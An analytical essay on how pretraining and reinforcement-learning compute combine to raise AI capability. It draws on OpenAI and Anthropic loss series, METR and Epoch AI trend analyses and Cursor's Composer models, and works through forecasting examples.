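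The premise about room to grow is the weakest. It was true in 2024 but is less true now, and the case for larger pretraining runs starts with the reasons why.

### The argument that they are

RL compute could grow very quickly at first because it started so small. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 6.5 points, the difference between o1 and o3 on Anthropic's index. Raising RL from 1 unit to 100 adds 13 points and takes the total from 101 units to 200. Another 13 points would take 10,000 units of RL and a total of 10,100, about 50 times as much as before.

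With that much compute, the developer could instead enlarge both stages 50-fold. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points, as the earlier estimates assumed, the model would gain 28 points rather than 13. By the time of xAI's Grok 4, RL used nearly as much compute as pretraining, so developers could probably no longer scale up RL without substantially increasing total compute.

This argument does not depend on RL needing a strong base. It works if the effects of pretraining and RL are additive, and would work even if the two were fairly good substitutes, as long as returns to each diminish. Complementarity would strengthen it.

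Raschka's separate reason is that pretraining supplies knowledge, fine-tuning and RL let the model access it, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets the model apply it. Throughout 2025 he said that pretraining was not plateauing, only less exciting than RL, and he expects the large companies to keep investing in it.

Growth in RL can also make a developer want more pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. Developers do this to keep the models small, so that they take less compute to run during RL and serving. Microsoft AI's reasoning model, for example, was trained on 30 trillion tokens and has 35 billion active parameters, which is about 43 times the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter.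 Such a model takes more pretraining compute than a larger model with the same loss. A developer that uses more compute to generate RL attempts can therefore justify more pretraining compute to reduce the compute each attempt takes.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. He argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and that the pace of progress on such predictors is therefore central to understanding AI.

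The table gives the main points in the series. The first two figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
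| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's | about 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

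METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

The factor of seven is approximate. Other ways of fitting the trend give between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. At most six of the 13 models came after GPT-5.2, so the steep line depends on few points. The shallow line averages two different periods. Its slope of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.09 over nearly four years, hardly more than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4 the series was almost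 flat, except for GPT-4.5.

### Doubts about the measurement

Because OpenAI measures loss only on a small amount of its own code, a change in its training data could distort the trend. Raschka gives choosing how much code to include in the training mix as an example of routine work that still yields gains. If OpenAI increased the share of code in 2026, its loss on code would fall faster than its loss on other text.

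Mowshowitz also reports a concern about the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k. Suppose that o200k divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total error would be averaged over fewer tokens. In that case, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be a real improvement that the chart hides.

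That error would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, so the break would look sharper. It would not create the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Anthropic's figures are some evidence against this, because they come from a different company and different text. 机器之心 lists losses of 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss fell by 0.020 a year between the first two models and by 0.043 a year between the last two, about twice as fast.

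About half of the recent fall comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Dating a model before its release puts it earlier on the chart than the others, so the true speed-up is probably smaller. Techkoll reports that METR also considers Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

### Two years of work arriving at once

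gw offers a simple explanation of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, an account that gw calls common knowledge. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI had meanwhile accumulated far more computing power than its last successful base model had used. Once the technical problems were solved, it could apply the accumulated improvements and run several larger pretraining runs in quick succession.

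The dates are consistent with this explanation. Spud arrived close to the break in METR's chart, and gw infers that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model that shares its pretraining, followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a gap that long would leave time for another run. gw considers this the hypothesis that other explanations must beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

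The average rate is also consistent with a delay. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.15 in three years and eight months, or 0.041 a year. If OpenAI's improvements had arrived evenly, the chart might have shown a roughly steady line at that rate instead of a plateau followed by a steep fall. A delay would not explain how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods, or whether a faster pace will continue after the backlog is gone.

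OpenAI's pretraining loss did not improve for years, and this seems to have been more because the company failed to build stronger base models than because it decided they were no longer valuable. It relied on RL during those years partly because RL was what worked. This weakens the argument that larger pretraining runs are unnecessary.

### Whether capability sped up as well

If pretraining and RL are strong complements, a much better base model should have made OpenAI's RL more valuable, and capability should have accelerated as loss fell. An additive relationship also predicts an acceleration, but a smaller one, so seeing almost none would count against both hypotheses.

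In the earlier comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, a loss lower by 0.028 came with 10 more ECI points. At roughly that rate, the old trend, in which loss fell by 0.022 a year, would add about 8 points a year, and the faster trend, at 0.156 a year, would add about 56. The faster trend should therefore have added about 36 more points than the old one in the nine months after February 2026. ECI scores have margins of error of a few points, so a change of that size would be obvious.

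According to Techkoll, METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI, in a note of 5 December 2026. METR explains how it builds the MCI in an appendix to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

This result does not depend much on the choice of scale, unlike the interactions in the chess experiment. Rescaling a score with any smooth increasing function changes the steepness of a trend but cannot remove a sudden bend. If loss really bent downwards in February 2026 and capability did not bend upwards, then either loss had little effect on the scores, something else slowed at the same time, or the loss figures exaggerate how much the base model improved.

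OpenAI's scores show the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, 27 points above o3, and its loss was 0.141 lower. At the GPT-4.5 rate, the better base alone should have added about 50 points, before any gain from additional RL. That rate may be too high, because GPT-4.5 also had better ordinary post-training than GPT-4o. Still, each point of capability took a much larger fall in loss in 2026 than the 2025 comparison suggests.

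The METR note, by Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposes that models differ both in the strength of their base and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes better use of long reasoning can score higher even if its base hardly changes. Models can write as much as they need on the ECI and MCI, so both kinds of progress can raise their scores. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from using more tokens well, and those in 2026 came more from a stronger base. Scores could then rise at a steady rate even as the main source of the gains changed.

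OpenAI's reports about answers without a chain of reasoning give this some support. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that with improved pretraining, models become much smarter even when they do not reason in words. 机器之心 adds that OpenAI found its models could complete more tasks without a chain of thought as loss fell. A direct test would limit every model to the same short answer length. If METR is right, scores on that test should start rising faster in early 2026, even though ECI scores do not.

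METR regards such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, and the authors offer the idea only as a possible explanation. The idea also leaves open whether OpenAI needed the better base to stay on trend. Capability would keep to a straight line if the better base replaced gains that RL could no longer provide, but also if RL gains continued as before and the better base added little. Telling these apart would require knowing how much RL compute went into each model, which OpenAI does not publish.

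The steady ECI trend is evidence against strong complementarity, in which a better base model makes RL far more productive. Strong complementarity would have produced a visible bend in the trend unless OpenAI cut its RL sharply at the same time.

Anthropic's models allow a closer look, because 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI for each of them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
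| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Scores mostly rise as loss falls, except that the August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points more than the August model with practically the same loss, and Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with almost no change in loss. Later training therefore still adds several points at a given loss. The November model scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2 with a loss 0.012 lower, which looks like the result of better pretraining, although it may also have had more RL.

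### A better base model without a larger run

A stronger base model does not always need more compute. Compute alone can hardly explain OpenAI's improvement. If ten times the pretraining compute lowers loss by 0.028, as the assumption about GPT-4.5 implies, then a fall of 0.141 would take five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times the compute. Starting from the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP behind models like o3, Astra would have needed about 10³⁰ FLOP. With diminishing returns, it would have needed even more. Unless the measurement is wrong, most of the fall must have come from better methods and data.

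Anthropic describes its own progress in similar terms. Sam McCandlish says most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, these include some that advanced the frontier, and many took much less. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. He thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He also considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it. A company could therefore need more and more compute even if its pretraining runs stopped growing.

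Patel and Han measured where pretraining improvements come from. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to far larger and more carefully filtered web scrapes. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

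Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements hardly interacted, and a purely additive formula explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they are independent, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than one in 2019 to reach the same score.

Patel and Han caution against reading this as proof that model design matters less. Many design improvements make larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot show that benefit. They also suspect that filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. The relative importance of design and filtering could therefore be quite different at the frontier.

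*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports even larger savings. It describes a base model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic compares models by bits per byte, a version of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. A run about ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, beat every open base model on this measure.

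The factor of 50 is an average of very different results. Against the same DeepSeek model, Magic's saving was 21-fold on mathematics papers, 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on solutions to mathematics problems. Magic designed its recipe for software engineering and AI research and gave less priority to subjects such as local news, so a developer who wants a broad base model should not expect the same saving in every subject. The post also reports loss, not performance after RL. It shows that a model can learn to predict code well with much less compute, but not that RL would improve it as much as a model that used more compute to reach the same loss.

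Better methods and larger runs are hard to separate completely. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more as training compute grows. In his made-up example, a technique saves 10% of the effort at 10²⁰ FLOP but is equivalent to four times the compute at 10²⁵. Pachocki similarly describes new algorithms in *An Alien Mind* as discoveries along the path of scaling, and observes that progress on them tends to follow access to compute.

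On the additive reading, more efficient pretraining also gives a developer little reason to shrink its pretraining budget. As shown earlier, a recipe that makes each FLOP of pretraining worth 50 under the old recipe adds a fixed number of points, so the best split between pretraining and RL stays the same.

The better recipe changes the split only if it brings loss near its floor, where each further increase in compute adds less. Magic's results show some flattening. Its loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte over runs of about 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so the last tenfold increase brought less than half the improvement of the one before. If the gain in points shrank in the same proportion, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would add 4 points instead of 10 in the reference example, and RL's best share of the budget would rise from 33% to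 56%.

Developers could run short of text before they run short of compute. Patel and Han observe that there is a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed amount of web text, and that repeating a small, carefully filtered set dozens of times gives worse results than using a larger set of lower average quality. A much larger pretraining run would then need synthetic text, some of which could come from solutions that models write during RL. Large companies already use synthetic text widely, but Patel and Han did not test how much of it a developer can add before the model gets worse.

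## What each answer implies for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that scores will keep rising at their recent rate. This is risky if part of the rise came from giving RL a larger share of compute, because that share can't grow indefinitely. How much of the recent pace will last depends on how far developers have already raised the share and on how pretraining and RL compute combine.

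### What a rising RL share adds

When RL uses a small part of total compute, a developer can expand it tenfold with little extra compute. This is no longer true once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. In the reference example, multiplying pretraining compute by ten adds 10 points and multiplying RL compute by ten adds 5, so the best share for RL is one third of the total.

Raising the share from 1% to one third at a fixed budget adds 5.9 points. Increasing the total budget tenfold adds 15 points, so raising the share gives the same gain as using about 2.5 times the total compute. The developer can make this change only once.

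Redwood Research estimates that a year of AI progress is equivalent to about 15 times as much effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. At that rate, this gain of 2.5 times equals four months of progress. A developer that raised its RL share from 0.01% to a third would gain 15.9 points, which is equivalent to about 11 times the total compute, or eleven months of progress. In this example, even a very large catch-up therefore moves the trend forward by less than a year.

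Progress should slow somewhat when the catch-up ends, but remain faster than it was before developers scaled up RL. Until then, only pretraining compute raised the score, by 10 points per tenfold increase. Once the RL share stops rising, ten times the total compute adds 15 points. If total compute keeps growing at the same rate, scores will therefore rise 1.5 times as fast as they did before the scale-up.

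### Three projections from the same starting point

Suppose that a developer has already reached the best share, with one third of its compute in RL, and that its total effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Three forecasters agree on its current score and on what a little more of either kind of compute would add. They disagree only about what happens further out. With p and r as the tenfold increases in pretraining and RL compute since the start, their formulas for the gain are:

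- additive: 10p + 5r
- multiplicative: 10p + 5r + pr
- elasticity of 0.5: 15 log₁₀ E, where 1/E = (2/3) × 10^(−p) + (1/3) × 10^(−r)

The table gives the points gained in each of the next three years under two plans. The developer either expands pretraining and RL equally, or keeps its base model and puts all the new compute into RL.

| Reading | Both stages: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | RL only: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
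|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Multiplicative | 19.0 | 21.8 | 24.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The differences between the rows matter more than the absolute values, because the coefficients are illustrative and the calculation assumes that better methods help pretraining and reinforcement learning equally.

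If pretraining and RL compute grow together, the additive and low-elasticity forecasts are identical, so a forecaster who expects balanced growth needs to know only whether the two interact, not whether RL can replace pretraining. If only RL compute grows, the additive and multiplicative forecasts are identical, because the interaction has no effect while pretraining compute stays fixed. The forecast then depends on the elasticity of substitution, and a low elasticity would almost completely end progress within a year.

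A limit on pretraining loss, as Pachocki proposed, would leave developers in roughly the position of scaling only RL. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are unsure how much post-training progress depends on better base models. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. Post-training alone would be very unlikely to achieve this if the elasticity were 0.5 and RL already had its best share of compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that developers would also use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Forecasts of progress after a limit ends would have to include those methods, whether the two kinds of compute are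 complements or substitutes.

### Observations that would separate the readings

The most informative test is to improve the base model after a period in which only RL grew. Suppose the developer spends one year scaling only RL, then increases effective pretraining compute 15-fold with RL unchanged. The new base adds 11.8 points on the additive reading. It adds 13.7 on the multiplicative reading, because a better base adds more when there is more RL. With an elasticity of 0.5 it adds 16.7, because the old base was limiting the model's performance.

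OpenAI came close to running this test in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that its pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast that year. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the ECI. That counts against the two readings that imply the larger jumps, but OpenAI may have changed its RL compute at the same time.

Progress during 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's base models stayed about the same, is less informative about the elasticity. When RL gets very little compute, it is the scarce input, so more of it would bring large gains even with an elasticity of 0.5. Those gains would approach a ceiling only after RL's share of compute had become large. OpenAI hasn't published that share, so we don't know whether its models ever reached the range where complements and substitutes would lead to different progress.

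Rising yearly gains under balanced growth would favour the multiplicative reading, but they could also come from the score's scale or from faster research, which raises effective compute without any interaction between the stages. An interaction of one point would make yearly gains grow by only about 15% from one year to the next, so a sudden doubling would need another explanation.

### The speedup of 2024

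Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast over the two years to the end of 2025 as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The ECI speedup starts five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, possibly because Epoch's method uses two connected straight lines, which can fit a sudden jump only by bending before it.

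Epoch AI later found a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models. The additive reading would lead us to expect both, because the rising RL share gives a one-off gain and a second growing input gives a permanent one. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the individual measures well, so the data do not settle how fast progress will be from here.

The two slopes give a rough idea of how much of the speedup could last. Non-reasoning models gained 6 ECI points a year and the reasoning frontier gained 14. On Kaplan's figures, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 65% as many points as the same increase in pretraining compute. If the 6 points came only from pretraining compute and methods, and both stages now grow at the pace pretraining did, the rate that could last would be about 10 points a year. On Ord's estimate, which gives RL a third of the value of pretraining, it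 would be 8.

For the whole 14 points to last, a tenfold increase in RL compute would have to add a third more than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The best RL share would then be 57%, well above the 25% and 39% calculated earlier. Part of the recent pace therefore probably came from something temporary, from longer reasoning, or from faster research progress.

### When each developer sped up

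An industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. Each rate in the table comes from Epoch AI's dated scores for the first and last models in the period.

| Developer | Period | First and last model | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – May 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 – August 2025 | o1-mini, GPT-5 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | August 2025 – April 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 Pro | 16.5 |
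| Anthropic | February 2024 – September 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 – June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Fable 5 | 22.4 |

OpenAI's rate of progress before reasoning models is very uncertain. If GPT-4 were at the bottom of its interval, the rate would be about 7 points a year instead of 2.2.

In nostalgebraist's account, each company sped up once, as it began large-scale RL, and the industry's speedup in 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI overtook the other companies and then set the frontier, so its trend and the industry's were nearly the same until Anthropic caught up. The frontier is not now moving four times as fast as it was at the start, as it would be if the whole frontier had doubled its speed twice.

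Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicates this account. Anthropic released this model, its first reasoning model, in February 2025, well before the late-2025 speedup. It scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier, but Anthropic's best score rose by only about 5 points over the next seven months. The model seems to have brought a jump without a lasting increase in the rate of progress. nostalgebraist's explanation can still hold if Anthropic used little RL compute for Claude 3.7 and scaled it up later, but Anthropic has not published the amounts.

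Neither company has slowed down, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a purely one-off catch-up. OpenAI's rate was slightly higher after August 2025 than before, although outside estimates had already put xAI's RL compute close to its pretraining compute by then. OpenAI may have had more catching up to do than xAI. Improvements in OpenAI's base models from early 2026 may also have made up for smaller gains from RL, keeping the overall pace the same.

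### AI-assisted research as a rival explanation

The late-2025 speedup at Anthropic also coincided with much better coding agents, which may have made its researchers more productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this possibility. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal benchmark, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees.

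METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

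METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. This alone does not rule out a rising RL share as a cause, because moving compute from pretraining to RL leaves the total unchanged. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speedup came from such a shift.

Part of the measured speedup may also have been a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that they fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone can't explain the data. The public ECI shows a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. Within the Opus line, scores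 rose about 13.6 points a year from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and 17.5 a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, only 1.3 times as fast.

OpenAI offers a partial test, since its researchers also have capable agents. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), another LessWrong post, cites OpenAI's own figures, which show researchers using roughly ten times as many tokens as in July 2026 and writing far more code, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should see a large effect as well. OpenAI's ECI scores also show no second doubling. But the number of experiments may depend more on available compute than on researchers' time, and better-chosen experiments could speed up progress even if researchers ran no more of them.

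AI assistance can't easily explain OpenAI's speedup in 2024 because, as nostalgebraist points out, the agents of the time were not good enough. RL is the better explanation. For Anthropic, AI assistance and RL may have worked together, since agents that help researchers build RL environments would make each unit of RL compute more valuable.

If most of the speedup came from RL's rising share of compute, growth should slow as that share stops rising. If it came from AI-assisted research, better models would speed up the research that produces their successors, and growth could keep accelerating. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of this acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, if it compounds. Mistaking a one-off change in the compute split for compounding research would therefore cause a much larger forecasting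 error than getting the growth rate slightly wrong.

### How forecasting models count RL compute

Published models often combine both stages into one quantity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats capability as a function of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with no separate term for RL. Larsen and colleagues' figure on the effects of a slowdown assumes a cap on general capabilities, though they note in the text that a limit on pretraining loss would leave less progress unused, because post-training could continue. Ord estimates separate returns for pretraining, RL and inference compute, which lets him forecast that further gains from RL will require much more compute once RL's share is large.

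Redwood Research's conversion from effective compute to human ability shows how a single total for effective compute can mix different things. Redwood estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by about one standard deviation among human professionals. Some of the evidence comes from exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The rest comes from programming contests and competition mathematics, on which o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about one standard deviation over the previous model.

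However, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 was in RL compute. If o1's RL compute was 1% of its pretraining compute, o3's total compute was only about 9% larger than o1's. The two kinds of evidence therefore describe different tenfold increases, and how to combine them depends on how pretraining and RL interact. If their gains add, ten times as much of both would add two standard deviations rather than one, at least on tests that suit RL. If the elasticity of substitution between them is low, the early RL gains would be a poor guide to later ones, because they came while RL compute was scarce.

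Defining effective compute as the increase in scale that would improve performance by the same amount avoids this problem for past models. Raising the RL share from 1% to one third then correctly counts as 2.5 times more effective compute. The error comes from assuming that effective compute will keep growing as fast as it did while RL was catching up.

If total compute in the reference example grows 15-fold in a year while the RL share rises from 1% to one third, the score rises by 23.5 points, or 20 points for each tenfold increase in total compute. A forecaster who extends that rate over two more years of the same compute growth predicts another 47 points. On the additive reading, if the RL share stays at one third, the model gains 35 points, so the forecast is 12 points too high, or about eight months of progress.

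Counting only raw compute causes the opposite error during the catch-up. If pretraining and RL compute were interchangeable, and a tenfold increase in the total added 15 points to the AECI, the 9% increase from o1 to o3 would have added about half a point. The AECI actually rose by 6.5 points. A forecaster using total compute in late 2024 would have missed nearly all of the gain from RL. If they had then raised their estimated return on compute to match, they would have expected too much from the next large increase in the total.

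## Whether a weaker base model can be made up for with more reinforcement learning

Some developers can expand their RL compute but cannot improve their base model. They may lack the compute, data or expertise to pretrain a base as good as the leader's, or they may have agreed with competitors not to train a better one. These developers need to know whether extra RL could make their model as good as one with a stronger base and, if so, how much they would need.

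### The catch-up calculation

Suppose the leader has used 10 units of compute on pretraining and 10 on RL. Suppose also that the constant-elasticity form describes how the two combine, with equal weights. A follower with P units of pretraining and R units of RL then matches the leader when

- P + R = 20, if the two are perfect substitutes
- P × R = 100, if the elasticity is 1
- 1/P + 1/R = 0.2, if the elasticity is 0.5

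The table gives the RL compute that the follower needs.

| Follower's pretraining compute | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 14 | 16.7 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | never |
| 1 | 19 | 100 | never |

A follower with 8 units of pretraining needs roughly the same amount of RL to match the leader whatever the elasticity. With 6 units, it needs between 14 and 30 units of RL, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of RL is enough for a follower with 5 units or less, because matching the leader requires 1/P + 1/R to be at most 0.2, and 1/P alone is already at least that. If the score is 10 log₁₀ E, as in the earlier examples, a follower with 1 unit of pretraining would stay at least 7 points behind the leader at this elasticity.

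Making up for a weaker base model with RL doesn't save compute. The leader's even split reaches its score with the least total compute, so the follower needs at least 20 units in total to match it. With 6 units of pretraining, the follower needs a total of 22.7 at an elasticity of 1 and 36 at an elasticity of 0.5. With 1 unit of pretraining and an elasticity of 1, it needs 101. A developer that is simply short of compute should therefore divide what it has in the usual way and accept a lower score. Using RL to compensate for a weak base model helps only when the developer has compute that it can't use to get a better base, for example because it got its base for free or promised not to train another.

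The follower's chances also depend on how much RL the leader has done. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the leader has 10 units of pretraining but only 1 of RL. A follower with 1 unit of pretraining can then catch up with 10 units of RL. Once the leader has done 10 units of RL, the follower needs more than 5 units of pretraining to catch up, however much RL it does. Once the leader has done 100, the follower needs more than 9. If the elasticity is low, a weak base matters little while the leader's RL runs are small but becomes a serious handicap as they grow, so a follower that caught up through RL in 2025 may not be able to do so again.

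P is effective pretraining compute, so a follower can also close the gap with better pretraining methods. If Magic's savings carried over to a broader base model, they could help a follower more than any practical increase in RL.

### Heavy reinforcement learning on a borrowed base

The clearest public example of heavy RL on a fixed base is Composer, a series of coding models trained by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Digital Applied, a marketing agency that covered the release, reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining did.

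In March 2026, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the base for Composer 2. Moonshot described Cursor's method as continued pretraining followed by "high-compute RL training" (Willison, 2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

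Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, building it on the same Kimi checkpoint with harder tasks, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article, attributes 85% of the total compute to Cursor.

| Model | Base | Cursor's training | Cursor's share of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 | more than 50% |
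| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining on code, then RL | about 75% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Harder tasks, new RL environments and methods | about 85% |

RL probably explains most of the improvement from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, since both use the same base model. Some of the improvement may have come from longer answers, because Composer 1.5 was also the first in the series to write out its reasoning before acting. Cursor's internal benchmarks showed the largest gains on difficult tasks.

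Composer 2 changed both the base model and the RL, so their effects can't be separated. Cursor reported that lowering the pretraining loss improved performance after RL, with better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent". This agrees with the chess experiments and extends their finding to a commercial coding agent. But it isn't evidence that base quality and RL interact, because a better base would still finish ahead if RL added the same number of points to every base.

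Composer 2.5 is the best evidence that RL can greatly improve a borrowed base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on the Coding Agent Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A company without its own frontier base model had therefore come close to those with one, at least in coding.

The shares in the table imply that Cursor's own compute rose from 3 times the compute of Kimi K2.5's pretraining for Composer 2 to 5.7 times for Composer 2.5. In the equal-weights example, that increase would add 1.4 points at an elasticity of 1 and 0.5 points at an elasticity of 0.5. Cursor has not published results that could distinguish such small differences, and it also improved its tasks and methods. Some of its compute also went into continued pretraining, so these ratios overstate its RL compute. Composer is still evidence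 against fixed proportions, because under fixed proportions a developer would gain nothing from raising RL compute so far above pretraining compute.

Cursor also had data from its users, which many followers lack. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that start-ups with such data can train specialised models through RL without a large compute budget for generating synthetic data. Cursor did something close to this when it trained Composer 1.5 further on real user sessions and compared versions on live traffic. Cursor reports that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A company trying to match the leader in medicine, law and translation at once would need data like this in every field.

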